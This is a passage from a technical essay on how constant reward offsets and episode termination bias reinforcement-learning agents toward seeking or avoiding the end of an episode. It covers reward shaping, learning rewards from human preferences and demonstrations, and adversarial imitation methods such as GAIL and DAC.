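An engineer can also get the sign wrong by accident. In *PhySA* (2026), a team trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with a survival bonus copied from the Humanoid task. The robot received the bonus only if its height was at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands 0.793 metres high, so it received −10 at every step instead. In a task where a fall ends the episode, such a penalty gives the robot an incentive to fall early. After the team lowered the threshold to 0.61 metres, the robot received the bonus on 94.1% of steps and training was no longer degenerate. The smoother motion the team hoped for still did not appear, so the wrong sign was not the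 only problem.

The offset in a learned reward function affects behaviour in the same way as a hand-written bonus, but nobody chose it, and its value isn't written in the code, where somebody could check it.

### Step penalties

The corridor's penalty of −1 per step is a deliberate offset in the opposite direction. Without it, an ordinary step would be worth 0, the goal 5 and the pit −9, and an undiscounted agent would get the same return however long it took to reach the goal. With the penalty, reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return.

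Müller and Kudenko compared two reward functions in a grid where the agent has to reach the opposite corner. The first gave 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the second gave −1 for every step. With discounting, both have the same best policy, because the goal is the only place where an episode can terminate.

A penalty is riskier when an episode can also end badly. If the corridor had 10 cells instead of 3, the direct route from cell 1 would return −5 and the pit would still return −10. The direct route would take nine more steps than the pit, so an offset of only −0.56 would make the pit the better choice, compared with −6 in the three-cell corridor. With 16 cells, the direct route returns −11, so the designer's own penalty makes jumping into the pit the best policy from cell 1 even without an offset.

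As the long corridor shows, small offsets can matter in realistic tasks. The offset changes the gap between two policies' returns once for every step by which their episode lengths differ, and that difference can be hundreds of steps when episodes can last up to 1,000.

### An offset as reward shaping

A well-known theorem seems at first to say that offsets are harmless. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

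γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it goes back, so it can't come out ahead by going in circles.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these extra rewards over an episode of N steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is

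shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

In an endless task with discounting, γ^N shrinks to zero and the middle term disappears. The agent cannot change its first state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

Adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential, as Müller and Kudenko note. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), the extra reward for any step is −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ), which equals c. With c = 2.1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −21 everywhere. In an endless task, the offset raises every return by 21 and changes nothing else.

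Termination breaks the equivalence. If an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(last state) remains, which here equals −21 × 0.9^N. The agent controls N, so it can reduce this loss by prolonging the episode. Without discounting, the equivalence doesn't hold in the first place, because a constant potential adds zero reward.

Grześ shows that the potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops. In an example where it isn't, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is greater than about 0.1.

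Setting the final potential to zero raises the extra reward for the last step in the corridor from 2.1 to 21, the discounted total of receiving 2.1 per step for ever. The direct route then returns 22.34, while the pit and waiting for ever both return 11. Each return is 21 higher than under the true rewards, so the direct route is the best policy again.

This correction is not available for an unknown offset, because the final payment depends on c. Someone who knew c could simply subtract it.

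Müller and Kudenko criticise an earlier paper for treating a constant shift as harmless shaping without mentioning the condition on terminal states. Researchers in reward learning could easily make the same mistake by citing the theorem to justify ignoring the constant.

### Effects on training

An offset can affect training even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state, and each estimate needs an initial value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that potential-based shaping has the same effect on several such algorithms as changing the initial Q-values.

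In an endless task with γ = 0.99, an offset of +1 is equivalent to lowering every initial value estimate by 100. The first action the agent tries then looks better than the untried ones, so the agent may settle on a poor action. An offset of −1 makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores more.

Müller and Kudenko show that learning can be sensitive to the initial Q-values. They gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential function, the true value of each state. The agent soon learned the route when its Q-values started at 0, but did not learn it within 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or +1.

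In experiments on Cart Pole and Mountain Car, neural networks were trained with shaping rewards to which different constants were added. The potential stayed at zero in terminal states, so the best policy could not change. On Cart Pole, performance stayed close to zero throughout with a positive constant, while agents with a zero or negative constant learned faster than agents without shaping. On Mountain Car, only constants of 0 and 1 led to reliable success, and 1 worked best.

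The reward at the end of an episode probably explains the contrast between Mountain Car and Cart Pole. At γ = 0.99, a constant of 1 comes with a final reward of about 100. A Mountain Car episode terminates when the car reaches the top, so the final reward encourages the agent to reach the goal. In Cart Pole, it encourages the agent to drop the pole. According to the theorem, the agent will learn better in the long run, but these agents did not do so within the experiment.

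Time limits can cause a similar problem. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, the constant that suited the starting values also produced a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, including when the 250-step limit truncated it. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) ran the clearest test of the constant alone in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, where they trained agents to protect a simulated network of 10 computers against an attacker. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so no offset could change the best policy. The basic reward was 1 for each step that ended with no computer compromised and 0 otherwise. The researchers added offsets of 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5 to this reward and trained 25 agents with each, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning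 algorithm.

At first the offset made a large difference. PPO trains one part of the system to choose actions and another to predict returns. An offset moves the returns away from zero, which causes large prediction errors early in training. The standard software limits the combined size of the updates to both parts, so large corrections to the predictions left only small updates for the part that chooses actions.

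Bates and colleagues then gave the two parts separate networks and limits, and adjusted some other settings. After that, the offset hardly mattered in the simpler version of the task. When the attacker and the defender moved in a fixed order, all 25 agents found the best defence with every offset, except for one failure with −1.5.

Some differences remained in the hardest version, where the order of moves was random and the defender could also place decoys. Agents trained with an offset of −1.5 let the attacker compromise 4.98 computers on average, compared with 2.69 for agents trained without one. The averages for the other three offsets were between 2.02 and 2.67. So a moderate offset did no visible harm once the algorithm could handle it.

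The researchers also measured how large the updates to the predictions were relative to the updates to the agent's choices. The ratio was 4.3 without an offset, 7.7 with an offset of 0.5 and 14.4 with an offset of −1.5. They suggest that the basic reward trains well because it gives the worst state a value of 0, close to where the predictions start.

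## Can the end of an episode be used to pin the constant down?

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal the constant, because it is added to every step in both segments and cancels. It would no longer cancel if one segment had more steps without the constant than the other. Knox and colleagues find such steps after an episode ends.

They continue every terminated episode in an absorbing state, where they fix the reward at 0 instead of learning it. Some of the segments that people compare are then early-terminating, meaning that the episode ends before the segment's last step and the agent spends the remaining steps in the absorbing state.

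Pinning the constant down this way requires both fixing the reward of a resting step and including resting steps in some segments. Fixing that reward would not constrain the other rewards if no segment contained a resting step. If the program could change the resting reward, it could still shift all the rewards together.

### The remedy in the corridor

Suppose the agent stands in cell 3, next to the goal, and a person compares two three-step segments. In segment A, the agent enters the goal at once and rests for two steps. In segment B, it waits for two steps and then enters the goal. Every step except a resting step has an offset of c.

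| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: enter, rest, rest | 4 + c | 0 | 0 | 4 + c |
| B: wait, wait, enter | −1 + c | −1 + c | 4 + c | 2 + 3c |

The difference is 2 − 2c, so the model predicts that the person prefers A with probability logistic(2 − 2c). This is 0.88 when c = 0 and 0.12 when c = 2. The two reward functions therefore make opposite predictions here, although they made identical predictions for every comparison without resting steps.

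Both segments contain the goal reward once, so it cancels and leaves −2 times the reward of an ordinary step. People who follow the model therefore choose A more often than B exactly when an ordinary step has a negative reward, that is, when c is below 1. In the undiscounted corridor, the offset above which waiting became worthwhile was also 1, so a person choosing between A and B is in effect judging whether the agent should wait.

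The same change shows up in the fitting. For a constant term b that applies to every step except resting steps, the derivative of the loss is now

(P − y) × (steps in A before rest − steps in B before rest).

If the constant c starts 2 too high, P is 0.12, but people choose A 88% of the time. The average derivative is (0.12 − 0.88) × (1 − 3) = 1.52, so gradient descent lowers c until the prediction matches the answers. If people answer as the model assumes, 100 answers to this one question usually determine c to within about 0.3.

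### Learning the resting reward

A program can also learn the resting reward, as some methods of learning from demonstrations do. Adding 2 to every reward then gives 1 for an ordinary step, 6 for the goal, −8 for the pit and 2 for a resting step. Comparisons cannot reveal this shift, because the padded segments have the same number of steps and so gain the same total.

The shift is harmless, though, if the agent also receives the resting reward during training. Suppose every episode continues at rest until step 100:

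| Behaviour from cell 1 | True return | Return with 2 added to every step, including rest |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, then rest | 2 | 1 + 1 + 6 + 97 × 2 = 202 |
| Into the pit, then rest | −10 | −8 + 99 × 2 = 190 |
| Wait for all 100 steps | −100 | 100 |

Every return is 200 higher, so the ranking stays the same.

Training software normally stops an episode at termination and gives no reward afterwards. The direct route would then return 8 and waiting would return 100, so the original error would recur. To prevent this, the programmer can subtract the learned resting reward from every other reward.

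Alternatively, the programmer can add a single reward at termination, equal to the discounted value of resting forever from the next step. With γ = 0.9 and a resting reward of 2, this is 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. Potential-based shaping requires this same final reward. The programmer could not calculate it when the offset was unknown, but here can calculate it from the learned resting reward.

### What the rest of the program must do

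The program should add resting steps only after a termination. If it also added them when a time limit cut an episode short, people would compare segments in which the agent appeared to have finished when it could have continued.

It must also keep the zero point fixed after fitting. If it learned the corridor's rewards correctly from early-terminating segments and then shifted them to average zero over the untrained agent's 20 steps, an ordinary step would again get +1.1.

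Early-terminating segments can be rare. A segment of k steps can begin at any of the T steps in an episode, but it terminates early only if it begins at one of the last k − 1. With 25-step segments from a 1,000-step episode, that is 2.4% of the possible segments. An agent that has wrongly learned to avoid the end produces none, so its new behaviour provides no evidence against the error. A program that picks segments at random may therefore have to deliberately seek out segments that terminate early, or keep old ones.

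### An experiment with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the remedy on human answers in a game where a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, for a reward of +50, or hits a sheep, for a reward of −50. Each move gives −1 on an ordinary road and −2 on brick. A roadblock subtracts another 1, and a coin adds 1. Since a coin can at best cancel the penalty for a move, the van can never increase its total reward by driving around.

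The researchers described these rewards to participants as dollars and told them to maximise the van's profit. Participants practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who scored too low on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labelled pairs.

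The team collected the pairs in two stages. The first stage contributed 1,437 pairs, in which no segment terminated before its last move. The partial-return model learned so badly from these answers that the researchers looked for pairs that might help it. They suspected that the model could not learn whether an extra move was good or bad, and only later recognised this as the problem of the constant.

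To build early-terminating pairs, they took segments in which the van reached the destination or a sheep on its third move. They cut off the first move and added a resting step at the end, or cut off the first two moves and added two resting steps. They then paired each new segment with its original. The two partial returns in such a pair differ by exactly the rewards of the moves that were cut, so the answers show directly what a move is worth. (The second stage also included pairs in which one segment terminated and the other did not.)

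For each learned reward function, the researchers computed the best policy and measured its average return under the true rewards. They rescaled this average so that choosing moves at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

| Training data | Partial-return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (1,437 pairs) | −12.7 | 0.999 |
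| Both stages, without early-terminating pairs | −12.7 | 0.999 |
| All 1,812 pairs | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

The middle row shows that the early-terminating pairs caused the improvement. The partial-return model failed when only those pairs were left out, and the other new pairs did not help it on their own.

A score of −12.7 almost certainly means the van kept driving without finishing. If the best policy returns 40 on average, for example, this score corresponds to a return about 500 below that of random driving. A crash subtracts only 50 from the return and a move at most 3, so a van that crashed quickly could not lose that much. The researchers had to discount slightly, with γ = 0.999, because a van that never finished could otherwise lose an unlimited amount.

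The result is strong evidence that the missing constant caused the failure and that people's answers can supply it. But these participants knew that every move cost money, and they had played a game in which nothing more happened after the delivery. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people who have to decide for themselves what a step is worth.

### Generated grids

Knox and colleagues also generated 100 grids of different sizes and had a computer answer the comparisons, using the same preference model that the program assumed. Each segment began at a random cell and followed three random moves, so some segments terminated early by chance. With 3,000 comparisons per grid, the partial-return model led to near-optimal policies in 91 grids and the regret model in 96.

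In a further test on 100 grids, 70 of them the same as before, the researchers left out all segments that terminated early. Without these segments, the partial-return model did worse and the regret model did about as well. Nobody could misunderstand the task or answer carelessly in this test, so human error cannot explain the difference.

The remedy is less reliable if people judge decisions but the program assumes they add up rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies this mismatch using computer-generated answers.

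In one corridor segment, the agent moves right three times, from cell 1 into the goal. A second segment omits the first move and adds a resting step. Someone who adds up rewards prefers the second segment with a probability of 0.73, because it avoids a step with a reward of −1. Someone who judges decisions finds no mistake in either segment and chooses each half the time. From these even choices, the program assigns a reward of 0 to moving right from cell 1.

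This need not harm the agent. Waiting twice before entering the goal is a mistake, so people who judge decisions still prefer entering at once with a probability of 0.88, and the program gives waiting a reward of −1. If the program can learn a separate reward for each action, it ideally gives the best action in every state a reward of 0 and every worse action a negative reward, so the agent chooses the best actions by avoiding negative rewards.

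In 30 generated grids, segments that terminated early moved the learned reward of each state's best action closer to 0. The effect grew with the amount of data, but the rewards did not reach 0 everywhere. Small errors can add up when an agent repeats the same steps. An undiscounted agent can follow a loop forever if the loop's total reward is positive, but if every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue.

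The researchers checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared an agent that maximised the learned rewards over time with one that took the highest-valued action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best circular path correctly predicted which would do better. Knox and colleagues warn that even with resting steps, an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced".

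### What is the time after the end worth?

Fixing the resting reward at 0 adds an assumption that does not come from the comparisons. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method imperfect. They doubt that people always assign zero value to the time after termination, since finishing one task may free the agent to do another.

Suppose a person values each step after the end of an episode at 0.5, because the agent can start on its next job. Entering the goal at once and resting for two steps is then worth 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5, while waiting twice first is still worth 2. The person prefers entering at once with a probability of 0.95, not 0.88. A program that fixes the resting reward at 0 therefore estimates that an ordinary step has a reward of −1.5.

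Valuing each resting step at v has the same effect on the answers as subtracting v from every other reward. A segment of k steps is worth kv plus the sum of (reward − v) over the steps before rest, and kv cancels when two segments of equal length are compared.

If the agent has another job waiting, the penalty of 1.5 is correct because it accounts for the delay to that job. The same rewards are wrong for an agent that has nothing else to do. In a corridor of 11 to 14 cells, such an agent should walk to the goal, but with 0.5 subtracted from every reward it would jump into the pit to save time.

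Using a single resting reward also assumes that the time after a success is worth as much as the time after a failure. Suppose the agent stands in cell 1 and either enters the pit at once and rests for two steps, or waits for two steps and then enters. The partial returns are −10 and −12, so the model predicts that people will prefer the immediate fall 88% of the time, but many people would probably prefer the later one.

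If 88% of answers favour the later fall, these pairs imply that an ordinary step is worth +1, whereas the corresponding pairs with the goal imply −1. With equal numbers of both, the program estimates 0 and predicts an even split for every pair. The answers are nevertheless consistent if people think each step spent in the pit is worth −2.

A program could represent this with two absorbing states, one for the goal and one for the pit, and learn a reward for each. It would then have to include both rewards in the agent's return, for example by continuing every episode to step 100. It would also need enough segments that end early at the goal and enough that end early in the pit.

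### Clips of different lengths

Another possible remedy is to let people compare segments of different lengths, without any resting steps. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that this works in principle, since comparing a single step with an empty segment determines the step's reward. Identifying the reward's sign doesn't depend on the exact form of the noise. Even if people always choose the segment with the higher partial return, their choices show which steps are better than nothing and which are worse.

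The theory includes the same assumption as the remedy of Knox and colleagues, that any terminal state is an absorbing state with a reward of 0. A segment that stays in this state throughout therefore has a partial return of 0 at any length. It can replace the empty segment, so both segments in a pair can have the same length.

Skalse and colleagues separately prove that comparisons of whole episodes, with discounting, determine the reward function up to potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential and every terminal state a potential of 0. A constant offset is shaping of this kind only if the task never ends. In that case the comparisons can't determine the offset, but it does no harm. If episodes can end at different times, the comparisons do determine it.

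In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the return is 1.34 for going straight to the goal and 0.21 for waiting one step first. The model predicts that 76% of answers will favour the direct route. Adding an offset of 2 to every step before rest lowers this prediction to 42%.

Whole episodes are often too long to compare, so a program might show a person short clips of unequal length. The formula for partial returns then treats the shorter clip's missing steps as worth 0, as if that clip ended in rest. This is harder to justify when the episode has not ended. If one clip shows two waits and another shows three, the agent is still in the corridor at the end of both, and the person may wonder what it does next.

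People may also judge a clip by its average quality rather than its total. Clips of different lengths then don't help pin the constant down, because adding c to every reward raises every clip's average by c, whatever its length, and the constant cancels again.

If people judge clips by average reward, a clip of two waits and a clip of three waits are equally good, so people would choose each half the time. A program that assumes people add up the rewards would infer that an ordinary step is worth 0, and it would not detect the mistake. It would infer the same value in Cart Pole, where every step is worth 1.

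### Do people take length into account?

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes an experiment on how the length of an experience affects people's judgements of it. Viewers watched short films that ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously and gave an overall rating at the end. A weighted average of the strongest feeling and the last one predicted the overall rating well, and the film's length did not independently predict it.

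Under the peak–end rule, people judge a clip by a weighted average of its strongest and last moments. The constant would then be impossible to recover from their preferences, just as it is with an ordinary average, because an offset of c raises both moments by c and so raises the weighted average of every clip by c.

The answers could be misleading, as a well-known experiment with cold water shows. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis, reports that subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they later had to choose which experience to repeat, most chose the longer one.

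Suppose we fitted a partial-return model to these choices, with one reward per second. The first 60 seconds are the same in both experiences, so the fitted rewards for the last 30 seconds would have a positive total. That is the wrong sign for a painful experience, and a reward model can make the same error for an ordinary step in the corridor.

The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of the peak and the end was large and stronger than that of duration.

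Other evidence limits the rule but does not show that people add up rewards. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research on how people in three national samples judged a whole day. The average of their feelings, weighted by how long each one lasted, predicted their judgments best, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Since days are equally long, we cannot tell from such data whether people average their feelings or add them up.

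All these studies asked people about their own experiences. Someone comparing two clips of a robot has a different task and may well notice that one robot finished sooner. The answers about the delivery van were good enough to set the constant, so the participants must have considered the number of moves at least somewhat.

However, they had been told what each move cost. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* notes that duration may affect people's evaluations when it is salient, and a stated cost for every move makes it salient. A designer could make duration salient in other tasks by showing a clock or a running cost next to each clip. But if the designer chooses the cost of a step, the answers will partly reflect that choice, and the constant will no longer come only from people's preferences.

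## Do demonstrations reveal what comparisons hide?

A person can also show the agent what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function that would explain such demonstrations. A demonstrator in the corridor decides when the episode ends, and the best decision depends on the offset.

Suppose a demonstrator in cell 3 can either enter the goal now or wait one step and then enter. With an offset of c on every step, entering now returns 4 + c. Waiting first returns (−1 + c) + (4 + c), or 3 + 2c. The difference is 1 − c. If the demonstrator chooses with the same logistic noise as in the partial-return model, then

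P(enter now) = logistic(1 − c).

This is 0.73 when c = 0 and 0.27 when c = 2, so demonstrations can distinguish the two reward functions. (The formula is the same as for comparing two ordinary steps with three, because in both cases the options differ by one ordinary step.)

A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals less about the offset. Walking straight from cell 1 to the goal is the best policy whenever c lies between −6 and 1, so a perfect demonstration only rules out offsets beyond those limits. Any offset within them is harmless in this corridor, but an offset of −3 would make the pit the better choice in the 10-cell corridor. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give this kind of transfer as a reason for wanting the true rewards, which let us predict behaviour in a changed environment.

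### What the inference assumes

The calculation assumes that time after the episode ends is worth 0 to the demonstrator, as the remedy for comparisons does. It also depends on assuming the right amount of noise. A demonstrator with c = 0 who is twice as noisy as usual enters immediately only 62% of the time, and a program that assumes the usual noise would infer an offset of 0.5. The program would still get the sign of an ordinary step's reward right, because any demonstrator of this kind enters immediately more than half the time exactly when that reward is negative.

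The program also needs a correct model of what else the demonstrator could have done. If the demonstrator can keep waiting and chooses again at each step, the standard noise model gives a probability of 1 − e^(c − 1) for entering, provided c is below 1. With c = 0 this is 0.63. A program whose model allows only one wait would infer an offset of 0.46 from the same behaviour.

Demonstrations can reveal a constant reward offset only if the demonstrator can affect the length of the episode. If every episode lasts T steps, an offset of c per step adds cT to the return of every trajectory the demonstrator could choose, so it makes no choice more or less likely.

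*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a common method for fitting rewards to demonstrations in tasks with a fixed horizon T. Its loss is the highest return possible under the candidate rewards, including a bonus for random choices, minus the average return of the demonstrations. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to both terms, so the offset also cancels here.

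With a variable horizon, the derivative of this loss with respect to c would be

(average episode length that the candidate rewards predict) − (average length of the demonstrations).

Fitting therefore lowers the offset when the demonstrations are shorter than predicted and raises it when they are longer. For the demonstrator in cell 3 who can keep waiting, the predicted length is 1.58 steps with c = 0 and 2.54 steps with c = 0.5.

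### What even perfect knowledge leaves open

Cao and colleagues examine how much a program could learn if it knew the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly. They consider an endless task with discounting and a noisy demonstrator. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, they show that the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

explains the behaviour perfectly. Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ measures the noise. Adding k to v everywhere adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, so the constant is one of the things the behaviour leaves open.

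Demonstrations from two people who share a reward function can identify it up to a constant if the two have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. In tasks with a fixed horizon, demonstrations also leave the constant undetermined, even when they determine everything else about the reward. Cao and colleagues remark that determining the constant requires directly observing the reward or the value in at least one state.

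Termination can supply such a state. If we assume the value after the end is 0, v must be 0 there, and we can no longer add k everywhere. The reward can then vary only by potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 at the end, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Some papers omit this qualification. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged "for any MDP" (the standard mathematical description of a task). This holds for discounted tasks that never end, but not when rewards stop at termination.

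### Rewards from a classifier

Demonstrations can therefore reveal the offset, but adversarial imitation learning, a popular family of algorithms, made little use of this evidence. These algorithms train a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D. The agent and discriminator train in alternation until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than guess.

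Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. The first two formulas below are common in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. The third comes from a later method, Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL).

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
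| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three formulas rank steps in the same order, but they differ in which steps get zero reward. In the corridor, if a classifier outputs 0.5 for every step, the first formula would give the agent a reward of 0.69 per step, so the agent should wait forever. Under the second formula, the agent would lose 0.69 per step, and the quickest way to stop the losses from cell 1 is to jump into the pit.

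*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced the problem to terminal states, which these algorithms implicitly assigned a value of 0. As a result, a reward that is always positive acts as a survival bonus and one that is always negative acts as a step penalty, regardless of the expert's goal.

Training the classifier doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In an example from the paper, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps, so an ideal classifier gives it D = 0.5. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets 2/3. The step back gets 0 because the expert never takes it. With the always-positive reward and γ = 0.99,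 the agent's route has a return of 2.44, higher than the expert's 1.78.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a more general condition. They imagine a perfect classifier that pays R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or alternate for ever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating is worth

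(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …)R = γR / (1 − γ²),

which is more than R once γ exceeds 0.618. Practical discount factors are usually much closer to 1.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the agent imitates the expert poorly and the classifier can easily distinguish its steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

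### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, or DAC, adds a step in the absorbing state to the record of every terminated episode, for both the expert and the agent. An extra input tells the classifier that the episode is over. The classifier can then learn whether being finished is typical of the expert, and the return from the last ordinary step T becomes

r(last state, last action) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

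For example, if the corridor expert takes three steps to the goal, one in four of its recorded steps is a resting step. If the agent jumps straight into the pit, half of its steps are resting steps. With equal amounts of data from both, an ideal classifier gives resting a D of 1/3, which AIRL's formula converts to a reward of −0.69. If the agent only waits, all the resting steps come from the expert, so the classifier raises the resting reward and finishing becomes attractive.

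The infinite sum equals γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ), and a program could add this amount to the last reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found this "much less stable" than having the agent learn the absorbing state's value in the usual way, from one step to the next. They don't explain why, but the large multiplier is a plausible reason. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1 in the absorbing state's reward immediately changes the value of ending an episode by 9.9, and this reward changes throughout training because the classifier does. Learning from step to step spreads each change over many updates.

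The researchers tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People supplied 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of absorbing states, the agent failed completely. DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. (The paper also reports a tenfold reduction in the amount of experience needed, but attributes this to reusing stored experience.)

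Another experiment used no demonstrations. The researchers fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so the Hopper robot received the same positive reward at every step. It still scored about 1,000 on the task's true reward, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The true reward includes a survival bonus of 1 per step, so staying upright for 1,000 steps would be enough to reach that score. A good result for an imitation algorithm on such a task may therefore be weak evidence of what it learned from the expert.

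### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues object that DAC uses the same absorbing state for every kind of ending. The classifier can still penalise the final step into a pit, but if the resting reward is positive, the long sum of resting rewards that follows may outweigh the penalty. They propose using AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward, without a learned resting reward.

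The argument again uses a perfect classifier, which now gives a reward of R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that loops before the goal loses as much on each wrong action as it gains on a right one, so finishing is better. An agent that ends the episode early with a wrong action also loses R and misses the remaining rewards.

The experiment used five small grid tasks. In two of them, only success ends the episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order or stepping into lava. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

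| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid the lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

DAC's 26% is about what an agent would achieve by opening one of the four doors at random. This fits the objection that DAC rewards an agent for finishing, regardless of how it finishes. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, which learned only from fresh experience, and they suspect that this version learned the terminal reward unstably. Some of the gap may come from their change to DAC.

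Neutral rewards did much worse than always-positive ones with some simulated robots. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 roughly matches the expert. With Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral formula and log D both scored about 0, while the always-positive formula scored between 1.0 and 1.1. On HalfCheetah, which has a fixed horizon, all three formulas scored 1.1.

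Early in training on one of these tasks, an agent rarely moves like the expert, so the neutral reward is negative at almost every step, and falling over stops these negative rewards by ending the episode. The perfect-classifier argument shows only that imitating the expert is even better than falling over, which doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet learned to imitate the expert.

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought, but these tasks don't justify so strong a conclusion. In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so an unwanted survival bonus encourages the agent to avoid falling, which it should do anyway.

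A bonus that was too large still hurt performance. Using D as the reward, with values from 0 to 1, worked in all six tasks, but using e^D, with values from 1 to 2.72, failed with Ant and scored only 0.56 with Hopper and 0.24 with Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect that e^D gives too much reward for steps that look nothing like the expert's.

### Two tasks that isolate the constant

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of small tasks that each test for one fault. Two of them differ only in the sign of a constant reward. In both, the agent moves back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, and from the second state it can also move to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

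An algorithm with a fixed bias passes one test and fails the other. The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times per task and scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, two implementations | expert level | worse than random |
| GAIL, a third implementation | worse than random | expert level |
| Learning from comparisons | from random to expert level, depending on the run | from random to expert level, depending on the run |

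The three versions of GAIL were supposed to be the same algorithm, but whether the agent preferred long or short episodes depended on which version was used. A researcher who tried only one task could have mistaken that bias for successful imitation.

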